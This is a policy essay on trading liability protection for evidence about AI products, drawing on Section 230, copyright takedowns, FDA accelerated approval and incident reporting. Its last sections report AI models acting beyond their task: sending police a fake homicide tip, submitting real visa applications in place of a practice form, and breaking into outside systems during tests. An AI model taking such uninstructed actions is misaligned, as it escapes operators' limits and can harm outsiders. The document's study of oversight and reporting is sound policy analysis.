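Section 230's lack of conditions has advantages, the most important being that it protects speech. Suppose that without it, a post earns its host one cent and losing a lawsuit over the post would cost $50,000 (both figures are invented). The host gains from keeping the post only if the chance of losing such a lawsuit is below 1 in 5 million. Almost any complaint would push the risk above that, so the host would remove the post even if it were probably true and lawful. DuPont faced the same choice over its implant polymer, but here the public would lose somebody's speech. Experts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) expect that without Section 230 some platforms would over-censor and others would stop moderating. The First Amendment would still protect some decisions to host speech, but probably fewer than Section 230 does, according to the Congressional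 Research Service.

Small firms benefit most from knowing in advance that a weak suit will end quickly. A forum with two employees cannot afford ten years of litigation, even if it wins. In a 2008 case, Judge Alex Kozinski warned that without firm immunity, websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites." In *section 230*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon treat early dismissal as the whole point of the law.

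They therefore object to an August 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, which held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Trial judges can still dismiss a case early, but if a judge refuses, the company can no longer appeal on Section 230 grounds until the case is over. More than 3,000 suits against social media companies can now go forward. The legal historian Jeff Kosseff argues that the court got the history wrong because Congress added the words "no cause of action may be brought" to prevent litigation.

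Early dismissal saves money by ending a case before discovery, but Section 230 created no other way to get the information discovery might have produced. A reporting duty could supply some of that information without prolonging weak suits, as long as a company did not automatically lose its protection for a mistake in a report.

That proviso matters because every condition gives a plaintiff something to dispute. The 2025 version of the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material, would give a defense to platforms that remove such material within 48 hours of learning about it. Even with a specific deadline, a judge would have to determine when the company learned about the material, which could take months of argument over internal logs.

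### Copyright, where protection has conditions

Copyright law provides a test of that worry. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and Congress created a separate safe harbor for them in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site that hosts users' uploads is protected from damages only if it names an agent to receive complaints, promptly removes material after a valid notice, and has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It also loses protection if it knew about the infringement and did nothing. The uploader can send a counter-notice, after which the site may restore the material unless the complainant goes to court.

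The conditions led to litigation. Universal Music sued the video site Veoh in 2007, arguing among other things that Veoh had not met them. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009 but went bankrupt a few months later, which its founder blamed partly on the legal battle. It won again on appeal after it had stopped operating.

But the notice-and-takedown system also produced a kind of evidence that Section 230 never has. Each written notice identifies the complainant, the work and the address of the disputed copy. The law does not require companies to publish these notices, but Google and some others send copies to Lumen, a public archive. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), drew a sample from more than 108 million requests in that archive. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the complainant claimed to own, and nearly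 30 percent of the requests were of questionable validity. Almost all of the sample concerned Google's web search, so the results may not hold for other services. An archive of notices also cannot show how much infringement went unreported.

Some people learned to exploit the conditions by copying a critical news article onto a blog, backdating the copy, and demanding that Google remove the original from its search results as an infringement. Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari identified more than 30,000 suspicious notices of this sort in 2022. Wilkinson had correctly predicted in 1997 that people would use notices to silence speech they disliked, but Tewari could prove it only because the notices were in a public archive.

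Companies also gamed the conditions. The internet provider Cox had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but its employees disconnected customers and then quietly reconnected them. A music company learned this from internal emails obtained in discovery, and in 2018 an appeals court agreed that Cox had lost its safe harbor. The written policy would have satisfied most inspectors. Similarly, a required pharmacist's review of risky renewals could be a mere formality.

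### Attempts to add an end date

Since 2024, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to give Section 230 an expiry date. In May 2024, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed one to force Congress to agree on reform, but the Congress ended without passing it. In March 2025, Senator Dick Durbin proposed repealing Section 230 outright through an amendment to a fentanyl bill, but the Senate passed the bill without the amendment.

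Two bills followed in December 2025. Representative Harriet Hageman's would leave Section 230 with "no force or effect after December 31, 2026," according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 6746 (119th) Bill Overview*. Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was referred to committee, so that date will almost certainly pass without effect. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), by Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham, would repeal the law two years after the bill's enactment and has eight other sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, but reporters at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, found later that year that the bill had not reached the floor. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when Durbin also retires.

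A narrower measure has better prospects. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators had included a bill by Durbin and Josh Hawley in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. The Durbin-Hawley bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse.

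The two sunset bills would set an end date but wouldn't require anyone to collect data before then. Their supporters also disagree about what is wrong. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025), Durbin and Amy Klobuchar complain that platforms leave up material that hurts children, while their cosponsor Marsha Blackburn complains that platforms take down conservative opinions. Hageman shares Blackburn's concern. If a study found that platforms were removing twice as many posts as before, Klobuchar might count it as progress and Blackburn as proof of censorship. They can agree on a deadline because it doesn't commit either of them to a measure of success. In *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, 2025), Hageman calls it "legislative malpractice"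 to grant broad authority without a sunset, a point that applies to any safe harbor. But Congress often renews expiring laws, so a sunset may change little if no one has collected evidence by the time it arrives.

Perault and Brennen's *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* comes closer to a design that lawmakers could learn from. One of its model state bills would let platforms test ways of reducing online violence, with relief from enforcement under several state laws, including those on defamation and privacy. A committee of outside experts could request data and would report on benefits and harms every year. The program would end after four years unless the state extended it for a fixed time. Consumers would be told that the company was still liable for losses the product caused, so the bill mostly offers relief from regulators rather than from liability to consumers.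 The bill has no comparison group and does not specify which results should lead to an extension.

### Whether Section 230 covers text that AI writes

Suppose the refill service shows its patient a comment in which another user wrongly calls the drug safe for people with kidney disease. Section 230 probably protects the company, because another user wrote the comment. If the company's own chatbot composes the same sentence, the company looks responsible "in part" for creating it, and the protection should not apply. The case is harder if the chatbot summarizes the user's comment and makes the error worse. Section 230 does not affect a claim over the renewal itself, because issuing a prescription is not publishing what somebody else wrote.

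Arnold told the Senate in 2023 that the most sensible reading of Section 230 treats generative AI as a content creator, and asked Congress to say so explicitly. Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument that February, saying that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, but remarks at argument are not binding. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to withdraw Section 230 from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, and the bill lapsed.

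Early lawsuits gave courts little occasion to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, the companies relied on the First Amendment when they asked the judge to dismiss the claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

If Section 230 covered what chatbots write, their makers would already have permanent protection from many claims without reporting anything, so they would gain little by accepting audits and an end date in return for more protection. A legislature that wants to trade protection for evidence should therefore first make clear that Section 230 does not apply to what chatbots write.

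## FDA accelerated approval: permission now, proof later

Section 230 gave companies protection from liability without requiring evidence in return. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does require evidence under its accelerated approval program, which began in 1992. The program lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness before anyone has shown that patients live longer or better on it, provided that the company then studies whether they do. The program's record is the best available guide to how often companies deliver evidence they have promised, and to what a regulator does when they don't. However, the program only gives the company permission to sell the drug, and injured patients can still sue.

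### Permission to sell and protection from suit

In 2000 Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but did not rule out the riskier injection method the clinic used. A jury set her damages at $7.4 million. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval did not block her claim, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. The majority added that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards," which matters when a regulator has limited staff and thousands of drugs to monitor.

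A year earlier, the Court had ruled the other way on high-risk medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. A 1976 law bars states from adding safety requirements for devices to those the FDA sets, and the Court treated a jury's finding of bad design as such a requirement. This protection from lawsuits covers devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per device. It generally does not cover the far more numerous devices that the FDA clears because they resemble one already on sale, a review that took about 20 hours. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules.

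Justice Antonin Scalia defended the result in *Riegel* by arguing that a jury sees only the injured person, while "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court." Lawsuits are poor at measuring benefit for the same reason. But his argument depends on the regulator having measured the benefit itself, and the FDA has not yet done that when it grants accelerated approval.

Drug companies agreed to expensive studies without any relief from liability because they could not otherwise have sold their drugs so early. Most AI products can be sold without permission, so a legislature that wants evidence about them has less to offer. Protection from lawsuits is one of the few things it could offer that companies would value. Prescribing is an exception because the law reserves it for licensed people, so permission alone may be enough to obtain the evidence, as it was for Utah's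 refill chatbot.

### From surrogate endpoint to final decision

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumor shrinkage on a scan, that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when immune cell counts could indicate within months whether a drug was working, while counting deaths would have taken years.

The company first runs a trial that measures the surrogate. The FDA then decides whether the result is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit," the standard quoted in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). If so, the company may start selling the drug, but it must run a confirmatory study to test whether the expected benefit is real. The FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one if the study succeeds, and can withdraw the approval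 if the study fails or the company does not carry it out. Each approval covers one indication, meaning the use of a drug for a particular disease in a particular group of patients, so a drug can lose one indication and keep others.

For the prescription-refill service, a surrogate might be the share of its renewals that a panel of physicians would also have approved, a figure that would be available in weeks. But it could be misleading, because a service that agrees with physicians 99 percent of the time might make its few errors on patients with failing kidneys. A confirmatory study would therefore have to count hospital admissions.

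### How often the proof arrived

The most careful count for cancer drugs is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024). It identified 129 indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023 and focused on the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 and neither for 19. The other seven had no results yet.

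The FDA's decisions did not closely match those results. The agency had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine became permanent without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Only ten of the 46 had left the market. Even if all ten were among the 19 that showed no benefit, almost half of those 19 stayed on sale.

The FDA would dispute that these were failures. In many cancers, it accepts progression-free survival, the time before the disease worsens, as a benefit in its own right. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found across the whole period, 19 were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on how many tumors responded, while one followed a negative trial. Whether the record is fairly good or rather poor depends on which outcome counts. Specifying the outcome in advance, as part of the decision rule, would prevent this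 dispute.

In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication from the original one, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. AACR reports Cliff's worry that running confirmatory trials in a different group leaves it unclear whether the drug helps the first group of patients, especially if the later trial fails. A refill company could create the same gap in evidence by launching with one model and then studying a newer one on healthier patients.

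*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), focused mainly on late trials and covered 278 approvals of all kinds since 1992. More than a third of the drugs with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates, and four were more than five years late, according to CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021. According to Medical Economics, the inspector general found that trials often stalled because the standard treatment had changed or another company had bought the drug, so some of the delay was nobody's fault.

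Many of the unfinished trials were simply recent. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 139 conversions and 32 withdrawals by the end of 2021, which leaves 107 of the 278 approvals undecided. The median conversion took 3.2 years, but the median withdrawal took about ten years for approvals granted before 2012.

Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs has since fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the figures would not yet include a drug approved in 2017 that takes ten years to withdraw.

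### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women. In that trial, 36 percent of women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who received a placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for the babies' health, and the trial was too small to determine whether the babies were healthier.

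The confirmatory trial began in 2009, more than a year before the approval, but did not finish enrolling women until 2018. American women had little reason to join. Pharmacies had been mixing the same hormone cheaply for years, and the main professional body for obstetricians recommended it. Approval then gave doctors another reason to prescribe it. An American who enrolled accepted a one-in-three chance of going without a drug that her doctor could prescribe. The researchers recruited most of the 1,708 participants in Russia and Ukraine, and only about a quarter in the United States.

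The results came out in March 2019, and the drug had failed on both main measures. Serious complications affected 5.6 percent of the babies in the hormone group and 5.0 percent in the placebo group. Births before 35 weeks were almost equally common, at 11.0 and 11.5 percent.

Makena remained on sale for another four years. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and the agency's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later. The company asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, but the FDA did not hold it until October 2022. There the company argued that the trial had enrolled mostly European women at low risk, and that the drug might still work for Americans at higher risk. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 the manufacturer, by then Covis, offered to withdraw the drug gradually. The FDA refused and ended the approval on April 6, 2023.

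Makena was thus on sale for twelve years, eight before researchers had an answer and four after. The slow recruitment delayed the result and also gave the company its best argument for ignoring it, since a large American trial would have been much harder to dismiss.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022, two months after the Makena hearing. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval, it must set the terms of the trial, such as enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies have to report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now itself a violation of the law. FDORA also replaced the formal hearing that Covis had used with a shorter process in which the company gets written reasons, a meeting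 and an appeal, and the public can comment.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed to treat a confirmatory trial as under way only if it has a target completion date, has begun enrolling patients and is progressing fast enough to finish on time. Officials in the agency's cancer center had already argued against waiting until after approval to start these trials, CenterWatch reported. They preferred designs that can show clinical benefit early in a drug's development.

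It is too early to know how well FDORA works. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, whose study of trial timing HCPLive describes, found that companies faced "few consequences for delays" before the reform. They want researchers to check whether the new powers change that. FDORA would have helped more with the last four years of Makena's history than with the first eight. The Makena trial was already enrolling when the FDA granted approval, so it could have met a simple requirement that a trial be under way. Under FDORA, an approval still lasts until the FDA acts to end it.

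A company can also avoid the program. Researchers who reviewed cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025 object that the FDA sometimes grants regular approval based on surrogate measures from the start, which "removes the safety net of confirmatory trials," as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported. Companies could likewise avoid a safe harbor with demanding conditions if they could get similar protection elsewhere without conditions.

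### Europe's yearly renewal and Medicare's conditional payment

European regulators grant conditional marketing authorizations for one year at a time. The company has to apply for renewal every year and show progress on the studies it owes. In principle, this makes the company responsible for keeping its drug on the market, whereas the FDA had to build a case for withdrawing Makena.

In practice, renewal became routine. The European Medicines Agency granted 30 conditional authorizations between 2006 and 2016. By the end of that period, 11 had become standard, 17 were still conditional, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none.

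European regulators gave Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a one-year authorization in 2014 and kept renewing it although its later trials missed their main goals. The agency's scientific committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. Families protested, the company asked for another review, and the European Commission sent the question back to the committee. The authorization remained in force during the dispute because European rules keep an authorization valid while regulators consider a renewal application filed on time. It ended in March 2025. If a safe harbor had the same rule, a company could extend its protection by prolonging the dispute over renewal.

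Medicare has stronger leverage because it can refuse to pay. Under coverage with evidence development, it pays for a treatment only if the patient takes part in an approved study. An early form of the policy applied to surgery to remove damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema. Surgeons were doing the operation widely in the mid-1990s without good evidence, so Medicare restricted payment to a federal trial, which enrolled 1,218 patients. By 2001 the researchers had found that 16 percent of one high-risk group died within 30 days of surgery, compared with none of the similar patients who received only medical care. They also found that some other patients benefited, and Medicare agreed to cover the operation for them.

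Restricting payment does not guarantee a useful study. From 2013, Medicare paid for a type of brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease only within approved research. The largest study enrolled more than 18,000 people and found that doctors often changed their treatment plans after the scan. But every participant got the scan, so the study could not show whether scanning improved patients' health. Medicare dropped the restriction in 2023.

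Both programs applied to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval in 2021 against the advice of the FDA's outside experts. The FDA let its maker, Biogen, sell the drug while giving the company about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare announced that it would pay for drugs in this class that were approved on a surrogate only when patients took them in randomized trials, which made gathering evidence a condition of coverage. Patient groups objected that the policy denied people a drug the FDA had approved. Biogen abandoned Aduhelm in 2024.

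### TEMPO: the FDA's bargain for digital health

The FDA is now trying a similar exchange with software, including AI. Its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a Federal Register notice, invited companies to ask the agency not to enforce certain rules against them. The most important is the requirement to get FDA authorization before offering a device. Companies can also ask for this treatment under the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review boards. In return, companies collect data on how their devices perform in ordinary care, share it with the FDA and later use it to apply for authorization.

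A company gets the FDA's forbearance under the pilot only when its device serves patients in ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for managing chronic illness and ties payment to patients' results. The FDA plans to choose about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic pain; and depression or anxiety. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients. Patients must give what the law firm Hogan Lovells quotes as "enhanced consent," which includes being told that the device is part of an FDA pilot.

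Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists four participants as of August 21, 2026. Dexcom combines glucose readings with AI advice for people with or at risk of diabetes. Cadence helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, which is close to what the hypothetical refill service does. SonderMind offers an app for depression and anxiety alongside ordinary treatment. Limbic uses an AI voice agent to deliver talk therapy by phone, in 20-minute sessions that a clinician oversees.

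The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that the participants have published little about their study designs. The exception is Limbic, which published a randomized trial of its therapy agents in March 2026. ACCESS began only in July 2026, so the pilot probably won't produce useful results soon.

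TEMPO has clear eligibility rules and a serious reporting duty. The FDA suggests that companies report adverse events, new risks and progress about every six months, and it asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. Because the goals are set before the data come in, they could be part of a decision rule. But in its notice, the FDA does not ask for a comparison group. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a patient's blood pressure fell because of Cadence's software or because somebody had started paying attention to it. Medicare will publish results for the organizations in ACCESS, adjusted for how sick their patients are. Researchers might use these to compare clinics with and without a TEMPO device, but nobody is required to.

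It is also unclear how the pilot will end. The FDA expects each company to propose a date for its application, but the notice sets no common deadline and no penalty for missing one. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, warned clients that the forbearance "may be temporary." Meanwhile, Medicare is expanding the surrounding program, ACCESS, and will add conditions such as chronic lung disease and substance use disorder in 2027, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. The FDA has also not settled how it will regulate generative AI in medical devices outside the pilot. It asked for public views in August, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

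Like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, TEMPO does not protect companies from injury suits, and the defense in *Riegel* depends on premarket approval, which these devices lack for these uses. Four companies joined anyway, which is modest evidence that, where the law requires permission, firms will provide data if regulators agree not to enforce that requirement, even without protection from suits.

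### Which parts a safe harbor should copy

The first lesson is to have the study running before protection begins. A company that still needs something from the government has a strong reason to recruit participants. Makena's case suggests requiring a substantial share of participants to be enrolled by then, because a trial that has only opened can stall.

Patients can reasonably object that waiting costs lives. Accelerated approval brought forward drugs that are now central to cancer care, such as pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer, which *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* cites among its successes. The size of the loss depends on what patients have to wait for. Suppose 10,000 people a year would use a product that has a 50 percent chance of working, roughly the share of successes among the cancer indications with results. Starting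 the study first delays access by six months but brings the final answer two years sooner, and a product that fails then leaves the market. If *B* is the benefit to each user of a product that works and *C* is the harm to each user of one that doesn't, the delay costs

0.5 × 5,000 × *B* = 2,500*B*,

and the earlier answer saves

0.5 × 20,000 × *C* = 10,000*C*.

Waiting is worthwhile if *C* is more than a quarter of *B*. For a dying patient with no other treatment, *B* may be so large that waiting is wrong. *B* is small for someone who can get the same blood pressure drug from a doctor. It is larger for a patient who has no doctor, so a legislature might let a service for such patients start sooner.

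Protection should also expire automatically, so that delay hurts the company. Makena's maker could keep selling it while the FDA had to prove its case against the drug. As the Translarna case shows, filing for renewal should not keep the protection in force. Since some delays are outside a company's control, the law could allow one short extension for a company that has met its enrollment targets.

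Loss of access is a much weaker objection to ending a safe harbor than to withdrawing a drug's approval. When the FDA withdraws an approval, patients lose a drug that some of them believe is helping. After a safe harbor lapses, the product can stay on the market, though injured people regain the right to sue. A company confident in its product could keep selling it. Some companies would leave the market anyway, as DuPont left the implant business, so patients would need enough notice to find other care.

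Recruitment is the hardest problem. Joining a study improves a person's chance of getting a product that isn't yet generally available, but once it is, joining can only reduce that chance, so people stop volunteering and the comparison can no longer be made. Medicare avoided this with lung surgery by paying for the operation only for patients in the trial. A legislature could likewise protect a company from liability only toward the people enrolled in its study, including those in the comparison arm.

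To some patients, this will look like withholding help for research. If the service has fewer places than applicants, somebody has to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. If it has room for everyone, the company could still serve people outside the study under ordinary liability, so those patients would keep both their access and their right to sue. The company would then have to decide whether it trusts its product enough to offer it without protection, and a refusal would be worth knowing about. But generous access outside the study would make recruitment harder again, so the legislature might have to limit it until the study has enrolled enough people.

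## Reporting duties: what must be disclosed and how reports may be used

A confirmatory study measures only the outcomes its designers chose, in the people who enrolled. It could miss the refill service's software opening medical records without permission, or a new version mishandling a drug the study left out. Lawmakers will learn of such problems only if somebody reports them, and a company that patients cannot sue has little reason to do so voluntarily. A safe harbor can make reporting a condition of protection, but it is hard to write a duty that yields usable figures and to persuade companies to be frank.

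*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. In a safe harbor, the main purpose is to compare the rate of harm with the AI system to the rate without it, and accident descriptions alone, however detailed, are not enough to make that comparison.

### What a participant must report

For the refill service, the law could require the company to report:

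- adverse events, such as every hospital admission or death among patients taking a drug the service renewed, whatever the company thinks the cause was
- near misses, such as a dangerous renewal that a pharmacist caught before the patient got the drug
- exposure, measured in months of treatment
- the version of the system that handled each case, including the underlying model
- the safeguards in force at the time, such as whether a pharmacist was reviewing risky renewals
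- the dates on which each event happened, the company noticed it and the company told anyone

Adverse events count regardless of cause because a company that reported only the injuries it had caused would have to decide for itself which those were. Some reported events will be coincidences, but these distort a fair comparison less than one might expect because they occur in both groups. Patients whose doctors renew their drugs also have heart attacks.

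The unit of exposure can distort a comparison of harm rates. In a hypothetical year, 10,000 patients use the service, 10,000 similar patients see doctors, and each group has 60 hospital admissions. The service renews every month, making 120,000 renewals, and the doctors renew every three months, making 40,000. The service therefore has 5 admissions per 10,000 renewals and the doctors have 15, so the service looks three times as safe even though its patients were just as likely to end up in the hospital. Measured per month of treatment, the two admission rates are the same.

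Including version numbers in reports keeps results from different versions from being lumped together. In the earlier example of 12 hospital admissions after 40,000 renewals, an old version might have handled 10,000 renewals, with 9 admissions afterward, while its replacement handled 30,000, with 3 afterward. The rates are then 9 and 1 per 10,000, and the average of 3 describes neither version. The refill company may not know when the developer has changed the underlying model, so the developer would need a duty to tell it. Such responsibilities remain unsettled, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists clarifying them among developers, deployers and users as future work.

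In July 2026, Anthropic's model sent the police a fake tip about a homicide in Philadelphia. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery and still left the police waiting more than two months. Such a deadline also favors companies that don't look for incidents. The law should therefore also require companies to search their records at fixed intervals.

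### Control incidents and near misses

Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and told Curi, Caputo and Fried that nobody had compromised its systems (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

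A week after these events became public, three federal agencies published guidance that calls such events control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. ("Super intelligence," or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company.

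The visa applications easily fit most of this definition. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and doing so took it outside the practice exercise. It is less clear whether these cases were "significant." Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than earlier break-ins to outside systems by the company's models. The guidance leaves a system for scoring severity to future work, so for now each company decides what is significant.

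The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the model had found the State Department's site but a network block had stopped it from submitting the form, that would have been a near miss. This wording again leaves much to the company's judgment. A safe harbor for one covered deployment can be more specific because its drafters know what the product does. For the refill service, the law could treat every renewal that a pharmacist overruled on safety grounds as a near miss, so nobody would have to decide what was foreseeable.

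These definitions are not enough for a safe harbor, however. If the refill service renews a blood-pressure drug for a patient with failing kidneys and she goes to the hospital, that is an adverse event but not a control incident, because the service was doing its assigned task, only badly. If a stranger hides instructions in an uploaded document and the software obeys them, that isn't a control incident either, because the guidance excludes actions directed by an attacker. Lawmakers need to know about both kinds of failure to decide whether the service is safe. The visa case, by contrast, is a control incident that injured no one.

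### Why counts mislead

Incident counts can mislead unless they are divided by exposure. If firm A reports 40 incidents in 1 million uses and firm B reports 10 in 100,000, A has four times as many incidents, but B has the higher rate, at 100 per million uses compared with 40 for A.

Both figures leave out incidents that the firms did not report. If a firm reports *n* incidents in *E* uses, and these are a fraction *r* of all its incidents, its true rate is

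*n* / (*r* × *E*).

If firm A publishes a rate of 40 incidents per million and firm B publishes 100, either could be the more dangerous, depending on how much each reports. If A reports 80 percent of its incidents and B reports 20 percent, the true rates are 50 and 500 per million, and B is ten times as dangerous. If A reports 20 percent and B reports 80 percent, the true rates are 200 and 125, and A is more dangerous.

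B's reported rate of 100 per million is also uncertain because it rests on only ten reports. Allowing for chance, it is compatible with an underlying rate of about 48 to 184 per million (a 95 percent confidence interval). A's 40 reports give a narrower range of 29 to 54.

Using raw rates also penalizes companies that monitor closely for incidents. If A improved its monitoring and began to report every incident, its reported rate would rise from 40 to 50 per million although its product had not changed. A would then lose its protection under a rule that ended it at 45 reports per million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by relying on outcomes that other people record anyway, such as deaths and hospital admissions. For other outcomes, they need an estimate of *r*.

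### Finding what companies did not report

Reviewers can estimate *r* by drawing logs at random, looking for incidents and checking how many of them the company had reported. But incidents are rare. A sample of 20,000 logs would contain about ten at B's true rate of 500 per million, and about one at A's rate of 50.

Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on suspicious cases. Of 40,000 renewals, suppose software flags 1,000 in which the lab results or the patient's later messages suggest trouble. Reviewers read all of these and find 30 incidents. They also read a random 1,000 of the remaining 39,000 and find one, which implies about 39 incidents in that group. The estimated total is about 69, so if the company had reported 23, its reporting fraction is one-third. The estimate is fragile, because a second incident in the random sample would have raised the total to 108. Most of the budget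 should go toward enlarging that sample.

Sampling also fails if some logs are missing. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it. The company found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as severe.

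The models in those tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. A lawmaker who saw only the number of break-ins could not tell whether customers faced the same risk, so each report should list the safeguards in force.

Reviewers can also match the company's reports against a list that somebody else compiled. Suppose the company reports 20 hospital admissions and a search of insurance claims finds 30 among the same patients, of which 12 are also in the company's reports. The company therefore reported 12 of the 30 that the insurers knew about, or 40 percent. If it reported the same share of all admissions, its 20 reports imply about 50 in total. The general formula, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, is

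*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of cases on both.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Insurance claims come fairly close to meeting this assumption, since a hospital files a claim to get paid, regardless of what the refill company reports. Complaints to the company are worse because a complaint may prompt the company's report, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Complaints that patients or doctors send directly to the government, as anyone can for a suspected vaccine injury, avoid some of this problem. A patient who dies at home without complaining may be on none of these lists, so reviewers should also check death records. Matching cases across these lists requires names or other identifiers, and the company would need patients'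 permission to share them before the first renewal.

Neither method catches a company that falsifies its records, so auditors are needed for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine AI developers' internal records, question their staff and check their claims. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditing the refill company should be easier than auditing a frontier developer, because pharmacies and insurers keep their own records of the same patients.

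### The candor problem

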